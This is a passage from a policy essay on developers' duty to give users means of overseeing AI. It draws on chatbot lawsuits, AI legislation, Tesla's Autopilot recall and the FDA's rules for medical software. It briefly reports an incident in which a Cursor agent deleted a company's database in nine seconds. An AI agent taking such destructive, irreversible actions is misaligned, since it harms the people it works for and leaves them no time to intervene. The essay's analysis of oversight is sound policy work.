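Low detection rates also make it harder to prove causation. A user who sues must normally show a greater than 50% chance that the missing feature would have prevented the loss. If users catch 30% of wrong deletions, the preview is worth its cost, but a typical user could not show that it would have saved their files. A user who could prove they were unusually careful might still win. In failure-to-warn cases, some states presume that the user would have heeded an adequate warning, which is generous given the experiments on warnings.

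The formula can favour other precautions when users catch few errors. An automated check that stopped 89% of wrong deletions, as Anthropic's did with the dangerous commands, would prevent 89 cents of the expected loss. If it cost 40 cents, leaving it out would be negligent. With the check in place, only 11 cents of expected loss would remain, so the 20-cent preview would not be worth adding even if users caught every remaining error.

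That result assumes the check can detect every kind of wrong deletion. Suppose 40 cents of the expected loss comes from files that look disposable but matter to this user, which the check would miss. If users caught 60% of them in the preview, the preview would prevent 24 cents of loss and be worth its cost after all.

### What courts have decided

Two American rulings from May 2025 bear on the duty to equip users, though neither decided whether one exists.

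In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. The court also found no evidence of negligence, and refused to treat releasing a model that makes mistakes as negligent in itself.

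The ruling gives developers a reason to display general warnings, even if these do little to help users. But the user in this case was a journalist, not Walters. The journalist checked the claim, found it false and did not publish it. The case would be different if a user had believed a false answer and acted on it.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother's complaint cited missing features, such as age checks and a way for users to exclude indecent content. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. On that reasoning, a missing stop button could also count as a design defect. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided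 whether the app was defective.

An earlier Canadian decision dealt more directly with whether users should have to check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known to trust one part of the site over another. Air Canada was a deployer dealing with its own customer, so the decision is a less certain guide to what a model's developer owes.

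### Bills, state laws and South Korea

Some bills in Congress would give users more rights without requiring specific controls. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings. It would make the claim in *Garcia* easier to bring elsewhere, but courts would still have to decide which features a reasonable design includes. The GUARD Act, introduced a month later, would ban AI companions for minors and require regular reminders to all users that chatbots are not human.

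State laws also rely heavily on reminders. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. California requires a similar notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires chatbots to suggest a break every three hours to users known to be minors. Both states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. These rules address emotional dependence and self-harm, but would not help users notice a wrong drug dose or stop an AI agent.

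Two other California laws come closer. SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires their developers to publish a way for people to contact them. Users can report a fault this way, but the law does not entitle them to an answer. AB 316 bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the injured person was partly at fault, for example for not pressing a stop button.

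South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, mentions users more directly than the EU's law does. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must have a plan for protecting users, arrange human supervision, and be able to explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible. But the law does not make the user the supervisor, and its high-impact areas, like the EU's high-risk ones, leave out most everyday uses of a chatbot.

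Article 14 is a useful model for the first position, that developers must equip users, but it excludes ordinary users. Existing law supports the second position more strongly, since both Article 14 and American product law put safe design ahead of reliance on the user. The third position is closest to current law, because developers of general chatbots and shopping agents are mostly free to choose their own controls. A regulator could test whether the EU is right to treat workers and home users so differently by giving both groups the same agent and the same Article 14 features, then counting the errors each group catches. If home users did as well as trained overseers, excluding them would be hard to justify. If they caught almost nothing, extending Article 14 to them would do little good, and lawmakers would do better to require automated safeguards.

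## How similar duties work for driver assistance and medical software

US regulators already ask whether people can supervise driver assistance systems and medical software. Driver assistance systems steer while the driver watches the road, much as an AI agent works while its user watches the screen. Some medical software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a clinician then has to judge, as a chatbot user judges an answer.

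### Why Tesla recalled Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, controls a car's steering and speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The car monitors drivers and warns them when they seem inattentive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, investigated whether the monitoring and warnings were enough. It reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Other drivers caused some of them, and Autopilot was irrelevant to others. But in 211 of the crashes, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.

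NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of these frontal crashes.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Some drivers crashed even while meeting Tesla's criteria for staying engaged.

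These figures cover only crashes, so they leave out the times when a warning made a driver look up soon enough to avoid one. They can't show how much monitoring changes drivers' behaviour, or whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. But they do show that a driver can pass the monitor's checks without watching the road. A user's click on an approval prompt is similarly weak evidence that the user is paying attention.

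NHTSA also found that Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It resisted their steering, and its steering function switched off if they persisted. Other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. In 55 crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver seems to have switched off the steering function by accident while cruise control kept the car moving. Forty-three of these cars crashed less than five seconds later. An AI agent could cause similar confusion if a user's correction stopped one part of a task while another part, such as a payment, went ahead.

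### Whether the recall worked

Tesla filed a recall in December 2023, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the update enlarged the alerts on two models and monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on. It also tightened the attention requirements near traffic controls off the highway, and suspended drivers from Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly failed to respond.

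The update also added an option to activate Autopilot with one pull instead of two. With this option on, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also cancel cruise control, and the car would slow down noticeably. But owners of cars already on the road had to find the option in a menu, and they could switch it off again, even while driving.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). If Tesla's duty was to supply the features, it had almost fulfilled it, but the completion rate doesn't measure whether drivers paid more attention.

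In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall update worked, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after finding 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Its testers also covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

Twenty crashes among two million cars could mean that the remedy failed or that it prevented hundreds of others. To tell which, NHTSA needed mileage, so it asked Tesla for weekly figures with and without the remedy. It also asked how Tesla had tested its changes on people, and whether Tesla had predicted what percentage of the relevant crashes the changes would prevent. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion. A regulator could ask the same questions of an AI developer that adds a reasoning summary or a confidence display.

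### How a jury divided the blame

*Benavides v. Tesla* began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove his Tesla through an intersection at about 62 mph (Claims Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing next to, and Benavides Leon died.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by the defence-side law firm WSHB, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal appears to be pending. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of such systems died in committee in March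 2026, according to Electrek.

The victims' side argued that the car should have had geofencing to prevent Autopilot from working where the crash happened, a camera to check that McGee was watching the road, and automatic braking that responded to hazards outside the car's lane. Only the camera would have depended on McGee's reaction, so the other two are the kind of safeguard wanted by people who say safety should not depend on users.

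The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, joined by NetChoice and two other associations, argues against the verdict in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that these features were not standard in 2019, and that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and cause a collision behind it. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's safety features. The associations warn that if adding one safety technology exposes a company to liability for leaving out others, companies may add none.

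A developer choosing an agent's controls in 2026 can't know which extra control a jury will think obvious in 2032. This uncertainty is the best argument from the car cases for leaving the choice of controls to developers. Florida law gives developers some protection, because a product is judged by what was known when the company made it. A published standard would give more, since developers could test their products against it before release.

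If the verdict stands, there will also be less reason to fear that any user's carelessness will completely excuse a developer. McGee was very careless, but that only reduced Tesla's share of the blame.

### When clinicians must be able to check the software

In US medical law, whether a person can check a program's advice helps determine how strictly the government regulates it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions:

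- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

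FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding, but it explains what the agency thinks a professional needs for this review. The software or its labelling should identify its intended patients and the information it requires. It should describe in plain language how the company built and tested the algorithm, including the data used and how well the software performed in clinical studies. The output should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. FDA wants companies to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader, which Passi and Singh also ask of agents.

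Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few standard measurements, but it does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event within 24 hours. According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, FDA warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on software, especially when time is short. But the agency has not defined "time critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, so companies have to guess which decisions count.

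The rule lets medical software companies either make a recommendation easy to check or satisfy a regulator that the software is safe and effective. The same choice would suit AI developers. If the user has no time to check, only the second option remains. A Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so under a similar rule its developer could not have counted the user's review as a safeguard.

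The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the software is designed to let clinicians review. The guidance recommends information to give them, but it does not require the company to show that clinicians who receive this information catch wrong recommendations. In a study by Qazi and colleagues, even physicians trained to evaluate AI output did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

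By contrast, software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device, however clearly it explains itself. FDA's rule is stricter about software for people at home, whereas the EU's AI Act gives people who use AI at work more help with oversight than people at home. In practice, FDA's rule may not cover someone asking ChatGPT about a rash. FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software, and a general chatbot may not count as a device, because the definition depends on what the maker intends the product for.

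### What usability tests can prove

Companies that make regulated devices often have to test them with people like those who will use them. In a typical usability test for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, nurses set doses in a mock hospital room. They get the same training and instructions they would get at work, and the test includes the tasks where a mistake could seriously harm a patient, such as responding to an alarm. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask the nurses what confused them. If the design caused a dangerous mistake, the company changes it and tests the pump again.

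Small tests are good at finding such problems. If 10% of nurses would misread a screen, a test with 15 nurses has a 79% chance of including at least one who would (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Small tests are much worse at proving that a problem is rare. Even if all 15 nurses read the screen correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%.

A developer could discover with a small test that people don't recognise its agent's stop button, but it would need a much larger test to show that users catch a certain share of the agent's mistakes.

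### Listed features or tested performance

A duty to equip users could cover features or performance. A feature duty would require a developer to include listed items, such as a stop button, a record of actions and source links. A performance duty would let the developer choose the features but require it to show that intended users catch a stated share of failures with them. Tesla's update count measures progress on a feature duty, while NHTSA's questions about human testing and prevented crashes concern a performance duty.

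Under a feature duty, a small developer knows exactly what to build. This works well for controls that don't depend on a user noticing something subtle, such as a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days. Warnings, summaries and approval prompts do depend on that, so they need a performance test.

For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the test might run like this:

1. An independent body collects errors from incident reports and users' complaints, and chooses which to plant without telling the developer. This stops the developer from choosing easy ones.
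2. The testers recruit people like the product's users, including some who know little about medicine.
3. Each person uses the chatbot to decide what someone in a written scenario should take. Some answers are correct and others contain a planted error, such as a dose five times too high.
4. The testers randomly assign half the participants to a version that shows the source passage beside each claim, and the other half to a version without it.
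5. They count how many wrong answers each group rejects, and how many correct ones. Otherwise a display that frightened people into rejecting everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose the law requires a developer to show that users catch at least half of the planted errors. If 100 people each see one error and 55 catch it, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so the developer has not shown that it meets the standard. If 220 of 400 people catch it, the interval runs from just over 50% to 60%, and the developer passes.

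A pass mark based only on the share of errors users catch could punish a developer for improving its model. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 errors per 1,000 answers. Six are obvious, and users catch 90% of them. Four are subtle, and users catch 20%. If the developer eliminates the obvious errors, the share caught falls from 62% to 20%, even though the number of uncaught errors also falls, from 3.8 to 3.2 per 1,000 answers.

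| Per 1,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 4 |
| Errors users catch | 6.2 (62%) | 0.8 (20%) |
| Errors users miss | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The new model is safer, but it would fail a test that required users to catch half its errors. A regulator should therefore use the share of errors users catch to compare versions of a product on the same planted errors, and the number they miss to judge whether the product is safe enough. A developer could meet a limit on missed errors by helping users catch more or by making the model err less, so the limit would probably satisfy many people who think safety should not depend on users.

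### Where the comparisons fail

Drivers have to pass a test before they use Autopilot on the road, and clinicians train for years before they use medical software. Chatbot users need no qualification, so they are unlikely to be better than drivers or clinicians at catching mistakes. Some do have more time, though. A driver may have five seconds to respond, while someone reading a chatbot's summary of a lease can spend an hour checking it, if they know what to look for.

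The ways driving goes wrong also stay fairly stable. Carmakers know that cars hit stationary vehicles, skid on wet roads and drift out of their lanes, so they can test for each. But people ask chatbots to plan weddings, interpret dreams and dispute parking fines, and no list could cover every way these tasks can go wrong. A developer could test the most common and most dangerous uses, but a good score on questions about medicines would be little evidence that the model gives good tax advice. For personal tasks, testers would first have to ask participants what they wanted.

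Failures are also easier to count on the road than in a chatbot's answers, though crash records have gaps. Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off airbags or similar equipment, and NHTSA found that airbags deployed in 18% of crashes reported to police in 2021. A chatbot's false answer leaves no physical evidence, and the user may never learn that it was false, so a regulator that waited for reports of harm before testing a chatbot would miss most of its errors.

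Finally, Benavides Leon and Angulo had not chosen to use Autopilot. The danger to bystanders like them helps justify strict measures, such as suspending Autopilot for inattentive drivers. Someone who lets an agent reorganise their photographs mostly risks their own property, and might reasonably resent a product that locked them out for approving requests too quickly. The case for such measures is stronger when an agent can email strangers or change an employer's database.

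Driver assistance and medical software offer a working precedent for the first position, that developers must equip users, because regulators in both industries have treated a person's ability to supervise automation as partly the maker's responsibility. Evidence from these industries supports the second position, that safety should not depend on users, at least as much. Drivers missed hazards that were visible for many seconds, and FDA does not count on a clinician's review when time is short. The third position's objection to juries deciding years later which features a product needed is still fair, but it is much weaker against a test published in advance.

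NHTSA could help settle how much driver-attention features reduce crashes by publishing crash rates per mile on similar roads for cars with and without Tesla's remedy. For chatbots, researchers would need to run a test like the one for medicines on several products, then follow the products' users for a year. If people using the higher-scoring products acted on fewer wrong answers in daily life, regulators would have good reason to require the test.
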